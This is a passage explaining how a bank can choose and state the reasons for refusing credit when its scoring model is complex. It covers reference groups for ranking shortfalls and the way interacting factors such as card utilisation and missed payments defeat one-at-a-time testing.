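The applicant's largest shortfall is 12 points on card balance when compared with people who just passed, but 20 points on length of record when compared with everyone. Both methods are lawful, but they put different reasons first. A letter could list all three factors here, but with forty factors the two methods might select different sets of four. The comparison with people who just passed is more useful to this applicant, because matching their average on card balance alone would be enough to reach 72, and nobody can lengthen a credit record quickly.

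Factors can also interact. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has used more than 90% of their card limit or missed a payment in the past year. An applicant who has done both would still be refused after correcting only one. If the bank tested one fact at a time, it would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. It would have to change both together to see their effect.

These difficulties mean that no short letter can describe a complex model completely, but the law doesn't require a complete description. A bank can tell the applicant that both problems need fixing, which is short, true and useful. If the bank can't find a statement like this that holds up when it reruns the model, it has a reason to use a simpler model for decisions it must explain.
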